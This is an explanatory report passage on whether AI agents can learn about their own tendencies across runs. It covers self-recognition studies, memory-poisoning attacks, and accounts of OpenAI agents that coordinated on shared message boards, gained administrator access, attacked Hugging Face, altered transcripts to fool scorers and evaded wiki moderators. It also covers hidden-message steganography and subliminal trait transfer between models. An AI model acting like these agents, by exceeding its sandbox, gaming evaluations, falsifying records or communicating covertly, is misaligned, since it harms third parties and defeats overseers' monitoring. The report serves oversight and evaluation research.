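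Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models on a set of texts, a tenth of them written by each model. When the models were asked whether they had written a text, their accuracy averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words. A model that always answered no would have scored 90%. When the models had to pick the author from a list, they were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. On the longer texts, only four models ever named themselves, and 98% of all guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these families.

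The texts do contain usable evidence of authorship, since Blandfort and Pawar note that classifiers trained for the purpose can identify the source model with high accuracy. Models also respond to this evidence in some way. G. and Lindsey (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026) measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own responses than when reading those of the other four. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. But models use a different mechanism to report whether someone else inserted text into their turn, so a model may process its own text differently and still answer questions about authorship badly.

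Models are somewhat better at detecting inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted statements into models' earlier turns that contradicted their usual preferences, such as a preference for blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. This task is easier than attributing an old log because the model can compare the inserted statement with what it would say now.

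When models judged whether logs of coding agents were their own, their answers depended heavily on misleading clues. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 said that nearly none of the runs were its own, rejecting even most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to another model's messages.

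An agent that is biased toward identifying successful runs as its own would misestimate how often it edits tests. Suppose it picks out its runs from a log shared by several models, and recognizes 80% of its clean runs but only 40% of the runs in which it edited a test. From the 200 runs with 4 edits, it would on average pick out about 157 clean runs and 1.6 runs with edits, and estimate a rate of 1% instead of 2%. Mistakenly including other models' runs would distort the estimate further.

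**A log from the same weights under another prompt.** In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries in the role of various characters, then asked the same model in its default role whether it had written them. On average, it gave an 89% probability of having written the librarian's summaries but 5% for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. An agent that denies writing a log because the log came from a different role is wrong about the weights. But it may be right to doubt that the log shows how it behaves in its current role, because behavior depends on the instructions as well as the weights. A behavior that appears in 2% of runs under a prompt that rewards speed could have a very different rate under one that asks for care.

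An agent may mistake a log from an earlier version for its own. Llama claimed summaries written by its base model, the version before assistant training, about as readily as it claimed its own. Assistant training can change behavior considerably, so a familiar style is poor evidence that the agent still does something as often as an old log shows. A version number in the log is a much safer guide. Wang and colleagues' comparisons on realistic logs help little here because they excluded text by other Claude models when testing a Claude model.

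An attacker who can write to an agent's memory may be able to give it a false history. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the forged entries describe safety checks that never took place. The agent treats them as its own past reasoning and skips the real checks. The attack in *MemoryGraft* (2025) uses ordinary documentation to plant records of supposedly successful tasks. A small number of planted records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved, and the agent copied their unsafe shortcuts.

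A forger could also change the agent's estimate of its own rate. Adding 600 invented clean runs to the log of 200 would lower the apparent rate from 2% to 0.5%. Models are poor at recognizing their own text, so an agent can't be relied on to notice the forgery by reading the log. Its scaffold would have to record where each entry came from, in a place that neither the agent nor the forger could alter.

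### When another model's record would do

It hardly matters whose run a lesson about a task came from. A tip that checkout requires a payment method is equally true for every model, and an agent loses nothing by wrongly believing it learned the tip itself. In Zhu and colleagues' system, one model attempts the practice tasks while another chooses them and checks the results, so the memory already combines the work of two models.

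Whether an agent can estimate its own rates from a similar model's log depends on how much the models differ. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, models mostly found the same exam subjects hard, but they broke policy as agents in largely different situations. A similar model's log could therefore show an agent which exam subjects it is likely to find hard, but it would be a poor guide to how often the agent breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer. To estimate that, the agent needs a record from its own weights, preferably under similar instructions.

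For this second purpose, the agent needs correct attribution, and a reliable label with the model version and the prompt would be enough. The agent doesn't need to recognize its own writing or have any special insight into the record, since outside analysts use such records at least as well. The same label would let an agent exclude other models' runs before counting, which matters most when many agents write to the same log.

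## Message boards shared by separate instances

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart wrote to the same message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both gave detailed accounts on August 26. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote the METR report. The agents learned a lot about their tasks and formed detailed beliefs, some wrong, about how OpenAI would score them. Neither account contains much evidence that the agents learned about their own model's tendencies.

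### From stray notes to a board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same package repository, Artifactory, which did not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see traces of others running at the same time.

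Agents had been leaving notes in the repository for months. On May 12, during training, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note asking for it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the repository.

OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning from past training runs to find out how the habit arose. In some cases, an agent first wrote a note into shared infrastructure as external memory for itself, or to test a system. Other agents found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and began using the same place to exchange information. Training then reinforced the behavior. OpenAI believes that models learned to collaborate in legitimate training, where they work with subagents through an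 official tool, and generalized this to situations where the tool was switched off. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common.

OpenAI removed the board in early July. Heavy agent traffic had crashed the repository on July 4, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which erased every message. It resumed testing on July 7, and by July 8 agents were communicating again, now writing their messages in folder names instead of files.

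The new agents could not have read about the old board, since its contents were gone. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use, so the model's weights may have preserved the idea of a message board. METR's account shows how an agent could also arrive at the idea by reasoning. The agent that founded the main board had noticed that it could create folders in the repository, and spent seven more hours on its task before judging it impossible. It then reasoned, perhaps partly because of its training, that other agents might have related tasks, and posted a request for ideas.

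The records could also remain available after a switch to another model. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found code and security keys that agents from the earlier incident had left in a readable part of the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. The second model belonged to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but had gone through different later stages of training. Its agents did not need to know who had left the material or whether that agent resembled them. Erasing stored messages would prevent later agents from reading them but would not remove a habit from the weights.

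### Who joined, and on which tasks

OpenAI started tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. An early news report, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), describes the model as producing multiple copies of itself, but the two later accounts show that OpenAI launched the runs and intended each agent to work alone.

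Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR sorted the messages and files from July 7 to 13 by simple text patterns, so these counts are approximate:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans and requests to wait | 3,810 |
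| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Agents with unsolvable tasks were far more likely to end up on the message board. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, though they did not plan it that way.

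OpenAI also found that participation rose with *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem. An agent that works for days has more time to exhaust the legitimate approaches and to come across the board, so this finding doesn't show that more reasoning makes a model more inclined to cheat.

Because of both patterns, an assessor who ran this model on solvable tasks with small budgets would have seen it use the board much less, and could have concluded that it rarely contacts other instances.

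### What they learned about the task and the scoring

Some agents had exactly the same task, and several of these formed teams. In the best-documented case, about ten hours after the board's founder posted its first message, a newcomer announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer read that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, and decided not to inspect it again.

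Identical agents working without contact tend to repeat one another's work because they may make the same choices. The board let them divide the work. The newcomer pointed out the duplicated work and began assigning tasks. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

Most of what the teams shared about their targets was information about the task. It would have been equally useful to an agent running on any other model.

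The agents put even more effort into the scoring. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the correct flag without breaking into the target. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that obtained its flag improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag this way, and warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

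This belief was wrong, because OpenAI had not included such a check. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents worked on making an improper solution look legitimate, altering their transcripts, and finding out how the scorer worked. The last effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find clues about the scorer. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR did not check these labels closely.

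The shared record spread a false belief as effectively as a true one. One agent confirmed the method for working out flags by comparing its result with a real flag, but no agent could check claims about the scorer this way, because a run normally ends before scoring begins.

### Agents that put their own runs at risk

An agent realized that the board could carry information out of a run that had ended. Before submitting its answer, an agent could leave behind a small program that would post to the board when the scorer examined the answer. The agent would never see the message, and a malfunction could ruin its score. Several of the first agents to volunteer triggered their own programs, setting off false alarms, and apologized. On July 11, after many failed attempts, one volunteer's program revealed the beginning of the command that starts the scorer.

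Some agents tried to recruit volunteers with little budget left, and argued that poisoned agents had nothing to lose. One volunteer still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up, but eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed the idea deleted its program minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its own score outweighed the small benefit.

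In another experiment, one agent urged a second to try something that might crash its environment, hoping to cause a useful reset. The second agent announced the test and promised to report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents declared the loss permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. The only agent that experienced the crash had stopped running, so without the board, no agent could have learned from it.

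There is only weak evidence that agents take such risks because they regard the other instances as themselves. In the reasoning that METR quotes, they mostly mention helping "peers" or "the collective", or say that their own run is probably lost anyway. When they called one another exact duplicates, they meant that they had the same task. This fits Hao and Ho's finding that models almost never identify with a copy unless finetuned to do so. An OpenAI researcher gave METR a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate with other agents in some settings.

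### Messages that outlived their writer's memory

Some environments reset during the tests. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from its memory and transcript, but messages it had posted stayed on the board. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board.

METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to their writers and found that two, both by the same agent, came from periods that a reset had erased. The agent's later reasoning shows that it noticed messages it had written but did not remember sending. Other agents seem to have anticipated this problem, since they occasionally saved copies of their notes on the board.

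The agent that found its own forgotten messages is like an absent-minded driver who has marked his dashboard. The agent recovered something it once knew, which is what Berker and colleagues mean by recall. It could learn from such a message what it had done earlier in the same run, but not how often its model does such things.

Observing behavior through a message board depends on knowing who wrote each message, but anyone could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Some agents responded by adding digital signatures, which prove that two messages come from the holder of the same secret key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had adopted them and signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message, and METR saw no sign that it had checked the signature.

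Agents also pooled their observations of the resets. One reported a reset and asked whether others had seen the same thing. An early theory was that a shortage of computer memory caused the resets, but it lost support when agents whose memory use had been low reported them too. Later, an agent built an automated log of exactly when resets occurred. Assessors study rare behavior in much the same way, by collecting reports from many runs. The agents sometimes did this badly. One predicted a wave of resets from very little data, and the wave never came. They were also studying their environment, and no one has reported agents on the board studying themselves this way.

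### How much of this was self-observation?

Some of what agents could read on the board came close to showing them their own model's disposition.

Teams with identical tasks were in the best position to observe their own behavior, because agents that compare results on one task have some of the data that an assessor uses to estimate *p(x)*, the rate on a single input. If 20 independent attempts have all failed, the model's chance of success on that task is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. But agents that had exchanged notes were not making independent attempts, and an agent can't tell from the failures alone whether the task is impossible or just too hard for its model. METR describes agents that settled this question by analyzing the target program, but none that estimated their own success rate.

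The board also showed each reader that hundreds of other agents, most of them running on the same model, were cheating. This is evidence about the model's disposition, but from a very selective sample. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for instance, the 1,200 on the board were only 6% of them, but a reader would have seen almost nothing but cheating. That 6% would not be the right rate of cheating either, because many of the other agents may never have found the board and so never had to choose.

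The behavior agents saw still influenced their own. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It treated other instances' behavior as a reason to do the same, not as information about a fault it might share. After one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. This is the clearest example so far of a record reinforcing the behavior it describes.

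An agent that understood the record differently could have reported the cheating or hacking. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

The first message on the board prompted many other agents to post, but the agent that wrote it concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time. An instance that sees other instances behave like itself may not be able to tell whether they share a tendency or are copying it.

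Shared weights may have helped more indirectly. Agents often seemed to understand extremely terse messages at once, and METR suggests that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, have enough in common to fill in what a message leaves out. An agent reading such a message benefits from its similarity to the writer but doesn't learn anything about itself.

METR's investigation itself involved a model studying its own record. METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, at least 122 of which came from GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents labeled behaviors, counted them and wrote up general conclusions. They had records of most of what happened in the runs, including the private reasoning, and instructions about what to look for. Even so, METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that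 a deceptive act was deceptive. Most of the transcripts came from the research model, so the agents were not necessarily being lenient toward GPT-5.6 Sol's own behavior.

This evidence suggests that the board gave agents a lot of information about their tasks, both true and false beliefs about scoring, and very little information about their own model. But none of METR's twelve systematic searches looked for agents drawing conclusions about their model's tendencies, so the transcripts could contain such reasoning.

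### What the board did to the assessors' records

A shared channel can weaken assessors' position even if the agents learn nothing about themselves, because estimates of a rate usually assume that the runs are independent. When *N* runs influence one another and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, they are worth only

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent runs. With a correlation of just 0.1, 1,200 runs tell an assessor about as much as 10 independent ones. The real pattern on the board was more complicated than this, but the sudden rise from 20% to over 90% shows that the agents' choices were far from independent. An assessor who treated them as 1,200 separate trials would be much too confident in the result.

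The agents also tampered with some of the records. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts to fool a scorer they imagined, and about 7% succeeded in altering parts of them. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the recorded result of an action was not the real one. In one, a test phrase planted by the agent appears in place of a command's real output. All the alterations METR found were obvious, small-scale tests. It found no agent that had used the method to fake a solution or had changed an entry after the system recorded it, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

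OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this. It acknowledges that models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but says no observed attempt to manipulate their "tool trajectories" affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither account addresses the other's statement.

Both accounts could be true. In METR's examples, the agent interfered with the tool, and the log may then have accurately recorded the false result the tool returned. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed the log itself. Its statement also comes in a passage about how the behavior arose in training, so it could refer partly to other runs. Because METR gives specific examples from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, the safest conclusion is that some records misstate what happened, in ways that so far look trivial. An accurate log of a false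 result would mislead anyone counting behaviors, including an agent that later read the log to learn about itself, as much as an edited log would.

METR's investigation had other limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on July 7 to 13, so it did not examine the boards that arose in training or the events of July 19. It found its broadest set of transcripts by searching for the main board's location and message format, so it had no comparison group of agents that never found the board. It estimates that its data cover a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board that week. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It caught this model making mistakes and could not rule out that a model involved in the incident had misled it. OpenAI also removed some details from the report, mainly to protect intellectual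 property, though METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was withheld.

OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks, reasoning effort and training come from its own analysis, which METR did not check. The analysis contains findings unflattering to the company, including that staff traced a June 27 security alert to agents using the repository as a message board and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

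### The German wiki

In September 2026, independent researchers published collusion.wiki, a report on about 18,000 posts that AI agents had written on a German wiki site. Most were on DSE wiki, a section for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Reuters, the researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agent activity. Fortune (2026) reports a lower count, more than 15,000 edits.

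These agents had to look up facts on the web under time pressure. A task usually had five rounds of questions. In one example, the agent had about 43 minutes to prepare after the first round, without knowing what would come next, and then 65 seconds to answer. Many agents received the same questions as earlier agents, so an agent that found the later questions on the wiki could use the 43 minutes to look up the answers. The researchers believe that the agents were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them.

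According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on May 24. A human moderator removed some of their pages on June 2. On June 16 the agents began coordinating in earnest, making about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2.

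Several pieces of evidence connect the agents to OpenAI. About half of the usernames appeared to refer to the company, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, but any agent could have chosen such a name. Of roughly 17,000 edits on DSE wiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which many companies besides OpenAI use. Internet addresses that belong to OpenAI provide stronger evidence. The tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages usually read a page within minutes of an edit to it. Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI's headquarters also began on June 21, with browsing patterns that looked human, and the agents stopped the next day.

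OpenAI has since acknowledged that the German wiki case involved its agents. It had first told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. It also disputed an outside expert's claim that the activity was attempted hacking. The researchers agree that these agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They do not know whether the task was part of training or a test.

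If the case was a test, the scores partly measured how well agents could find other agents' answers. If it was training, OpenAI may have rewarded them for doing so. The dates overlap with the early notes in OpenAI's package repository, which makes an accident confined to one piece of software less likely. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models in the Hugging Face incident had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

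The wiki adds little evidence of self-observation. The posts the researchers describe contain questions, answers, data and ways around restrictions, all of which concern the task and the test. The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they could not see what an agent concluded from other agents' posts.

Volunteers have since looked for similar activity elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on September 10 that one group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most finds were only a handful of posts, and the group had not linked most of the new sites to any company. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and it promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

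## Messages hidden in ordinary output

Anyone who found the agents' message board could read it. Instances might instead hide messages for other instances of the same model in text that looks like ordinary work. By late 2026, several models could do this with short messages when researchers asked them to, though those messages were not about the agents' own behavior. Passing on the rate of a behavior would take very little hidden information, but collecting reports from enough runs to measure that rate would be much harder.

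### What hiding a message requires

*Steganography* means concealing a message in text that reads normally. For example, an instance might write travel advice whose wording also tells another instance whether it edited a test. It differs from several other kinds of communication:

- Encryption hides the content of a message, but anyone can see that there is a message.
- Private shorthand is hard for outsiders to follow, but the writer isn't trying to conceal it. The terse messages on the agents' board were mostly like this.
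- An open message that nobody happens to read is available to anyone who looks, like the notes that agents left in OpenAI's package repository for months.

Steganography needs a writer, a reader, a convention they share, and text that survives until the reader gets it. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, describe the convention as a set of possible messages, a rule for turning a message into text, and a rule for recovering the message from the text. A memory system that summarizes the text before the reader gets it may destroy the message. Hosted models also make steganography harder. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), most methods that generate text with a language model require both sides to have direct access to the same model, and a hosted model's probabilities can vary even for the same prompt.

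The writer or the reader can also make mistakes. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave three recent models a short message and a rule for hiding it, then asked each model to recover the messages from its own texts. In 168 of 7,200 texts, the reader missed a recoverable message. The researchers also changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original message in 44 cases and the changed one in four, probably because it guessed a plausible word from a partial reading. An agent that read a hidden tally this way might report the number it expected to find.

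### Why copies might already share a convention

Copies of one model can be good at choosing the same convention without communicating. When Motwani and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 independently choose a scheme for hiding messages, the copies' choices matched about 56% of the time for simple schemes and 16% for complex ones.

*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested newer models without suggesting any scheme. One instance received two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate instance of the same model read the descriptions and picked the word it thought was the target, so each game carried one bit. The researchers played each of 300 word pairs twice, with a different target each time, and counted a success only if the reader was right both times, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. In a harder version, the writer had to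 avoid signals that an uninformed reader would notice. Descriptions that another model flagged as obvious signals counted as failures.

| Model | Any signal allowed | Hidden signals only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 5% |

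The second column is more informative because writers often just labeled the target when any signal was allowed. Unfinished answers also counted as failures, and DeepSeek V4 Pro often ran out of space while considering how to hide its signal.

Shirnin and Kudelya then paired models from different families, using 30 word pairs on which three models had all succeeded with copies of themselves. Success fell from 100% to between 40% and 83%, depending on the pairing. Selecting word pairs that already worked within each model exaggerates this drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro read gpt-oss-120b's signals correctly 83% of the time, so a capable reader can partly make up for having different weights from the sender.

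Tailor and colleagues found a larger difference between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash often hid messages in patterns that its instructions had not specified. On 158 texts with one such pattern, nearly all of them Gemini's, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Most of Claude's failures, at least, came from lacking the convention. On 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude recovered 5 messages before the researchers explained how to find them and 57 afterward, while GPT went from 16 to 30.

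Neither team paired successive versions of one model, the case that matters most for a message left for a successor.

### How little capacity a rate needs

Suppose each run of the coding agent hides one bit in its output, a 1 if it edited a failing test and a 0 if it didn't. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a reader needs about

*N* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

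runs. For a rate near 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this is about 1,500 runs, of which about 15 would contain a 1. Once an instance had the total, it could pass it on in just 11 bits, which are enough to distinguish 2,048 numbers.

Collecting the bits is the hard part. All 1,500 writers have to follow the convention, and one reader has to find their outputs and read 750,000 tokens, at 500 tokens per output. If runs that edited a test were less likely to report it, the estimate would be too low.

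Reading errors would distort the measured rate of a rare behavior, as a judge model's labeling mistakes do. Before the researchers counted flagged descriptions as failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reader succeeded on 96.3% of word pairs in the harder version. If mistakes in the two games were independent, it misread about 1.9% of bits. If the true rate were 1%, such a reader would read the bit as 1 in about 2.8% of runs. Even if it corrected for its errors, it would need about 4,500 runs for the same precision.

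Hidden messages would also be unnecessary for reporting behavior that is already visible in the outputs. An instance that could read 1,500 finished jobs could look for edited tests in the code. It would need hidden messages only for facts that the outputs don't show, such as whether the instance that wrote the code had suspected an evaluation and behaved differently because of it.

### Ability and spontaneous use

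In most of these experiments, the models knew their task was to hide or recover a message. Shirnin and Kudelya warn that their results are not evidence that models would do this in ordinary deployment, where nobody gives them that objective. A model that can hide a message it already has may also be unable to conceal its reasoning. In February 2026, *NEST* found that frontier models could not yet reliably reason in hidden form.

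Models could start hiding messages without any general wish to deceive. Motwani and colleagues point out that if agents do better by colluding and lose reward only when they are caught, secret collusion earns the most reward. In one of their tests, GPT-4 acted as an investment adviser with inside information and instructions not to share it. It refused to share it until the researchers supplied knowledge that the user also had and the monitor supposedly lacked, and then it passed the information on covertly.

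*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result to spontaneous use of hidden messages. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents developed a convention through repeated feedback, even though the sender had instructions to keep its information confidential. The reader reached 98.8% accuracy with its history of earlier rounds but stayed near chance without it. This suggests that keeping runs separate would prevent at least some conventions from forming.

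None of these papers reports a deployed system in which instances hid messages for one another. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a check can detect only the conventions it was designed to detect. Tailor and colleagues knew every message in advance, but their original checks still missed 706 texts whose messages the researchers could later reconstruct.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

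One model can also influence another through text that contains no message. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers, then finetuned a "student" model on them. The student often acquired the teacher's preference. In one case, it chose the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% (Hughes, 2026, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*).

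*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to the models' activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, along with the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the learned shift from the student, more than half of the trait-related behavior disappeared. Other models represent the same concept differently, so the numbers transmit the preference to them much less effectively. This transfer isn't steganography, because the teacher doesn't intend to send a message and the student doesn't decode one.

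In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which similarities matter, mainly using small Pythia models. They counted a transfer as clear when a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
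| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Clear transfers were more common in every row than chance would explain, so the effect doesn't require a shared origin, though a shared origin makes it much stronger. A later version also couldn't count on a fixed code. Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) found that the numbers that best instill a preference vary between models, and even between training runs that follow the same recipe.

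More consequential traits can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at a chess task, then trained students from the same base model on number sequences it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, so a test without women's names would have missed the behavior. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. Training on text alone was enough to pass on a simpler skill, raising a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%.

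Subliminal learning passes on a disposition rather than information about it. The chess students acquired a tendency to cheat, but no record of how often the teacher had cheated. The effect therefore doesn't help an instance learn about its model's dispositions. But it does mean a developer can't rule out an inherited tendency by checking that the training data never mentions it.

### Training data as a slow channel

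When a developer trains a new model on an older model's output, the training data becomes a channel from the older model to the new one. This channel is slow, partly because sampled text is noisy, and published demonstrations typically use tens of thousands of examples.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave a teacher model a trait by applying a known shift to its activations, then measured how much of the trait a student model recovered. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences. Students that saw only the sampled numbers fell well short even with tens of thousands of sequences. Each sampled number is a single draw, so it provides little information about the probabilities behind it, just as a single run provides an assessor with little information about how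 often a behavior occurs.

In Chen and colleagues' approximation, each component of the trait affects the numbers with some strength λ. After *k* training steps of size η, a student without sampling noise has recovered a share

1 − (1 − ηλ)^*k*

of that component. Components that barely affect the numbers therefore need the most training, but the extra training also amplifies the sampling noise in them. New samples reduce the noise, while more training on the same samples cannot.

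Whether a student model picks up a hidden trait also depends on how it is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. Students named the cat as their favorite animal 3% of the time when all their weights could change, and 87% of the time when trained with the smallest adapter, an add-on that restricts how the weights can change. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an artifact of such adapters and was strongest at intermediate sizes. Feng and colleagues tuned the training separately for each size and found that smaller adapters almost always transferred more of the trait. Adding more data and restraining training in other ways also strengthened the effect, so adapters don't fully explain it. Nief and colleagues also found that a trait often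 disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training.

A trait can last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on numbers the first had generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation, then lost about 10% of its remaining value each generation, reaching 21.1% in the tenth. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These figures come from only three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter.

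When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its activations still showed a shift toward the trait. Assessors who tested only without the prompt would have measured a rate of zero, even though the tendency reappeared with the prompt in place.

Every generation in this experiment started from the same weights. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that transfer would be much weaker if a developer trained its next model from new starting weights.

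A new model could learn about dispositions more directly from readable text. Its training data may include research papers with measured rates, incident reports or old agents' posts describing how earlier models behaved. But as with any log from an earlier version, those rates might not hold for the new model.

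## Keeping runs separate, and what assessors can still do without it

Developers can preserve single-context blindness by stopping information from passing between runs. Each measure blocks a different channel, so developers need several at once. Most of the public detail about these measures comes from OpenAI, which rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face attack. Separation takes a lot of resources, and agents in ordinary use often have memory, so assessors also need methods that work on agents with a record of their past.

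### What each measure closes

Starting every run with empty memory keeps agents from using persistent memory to observe their past behavior. If the scaffold also withholds old logs, agents can't reread past runs. This is easy to do because the developer only has to leave the memory and logs out of the context, but it doesn't affect what an agent finds during the run.

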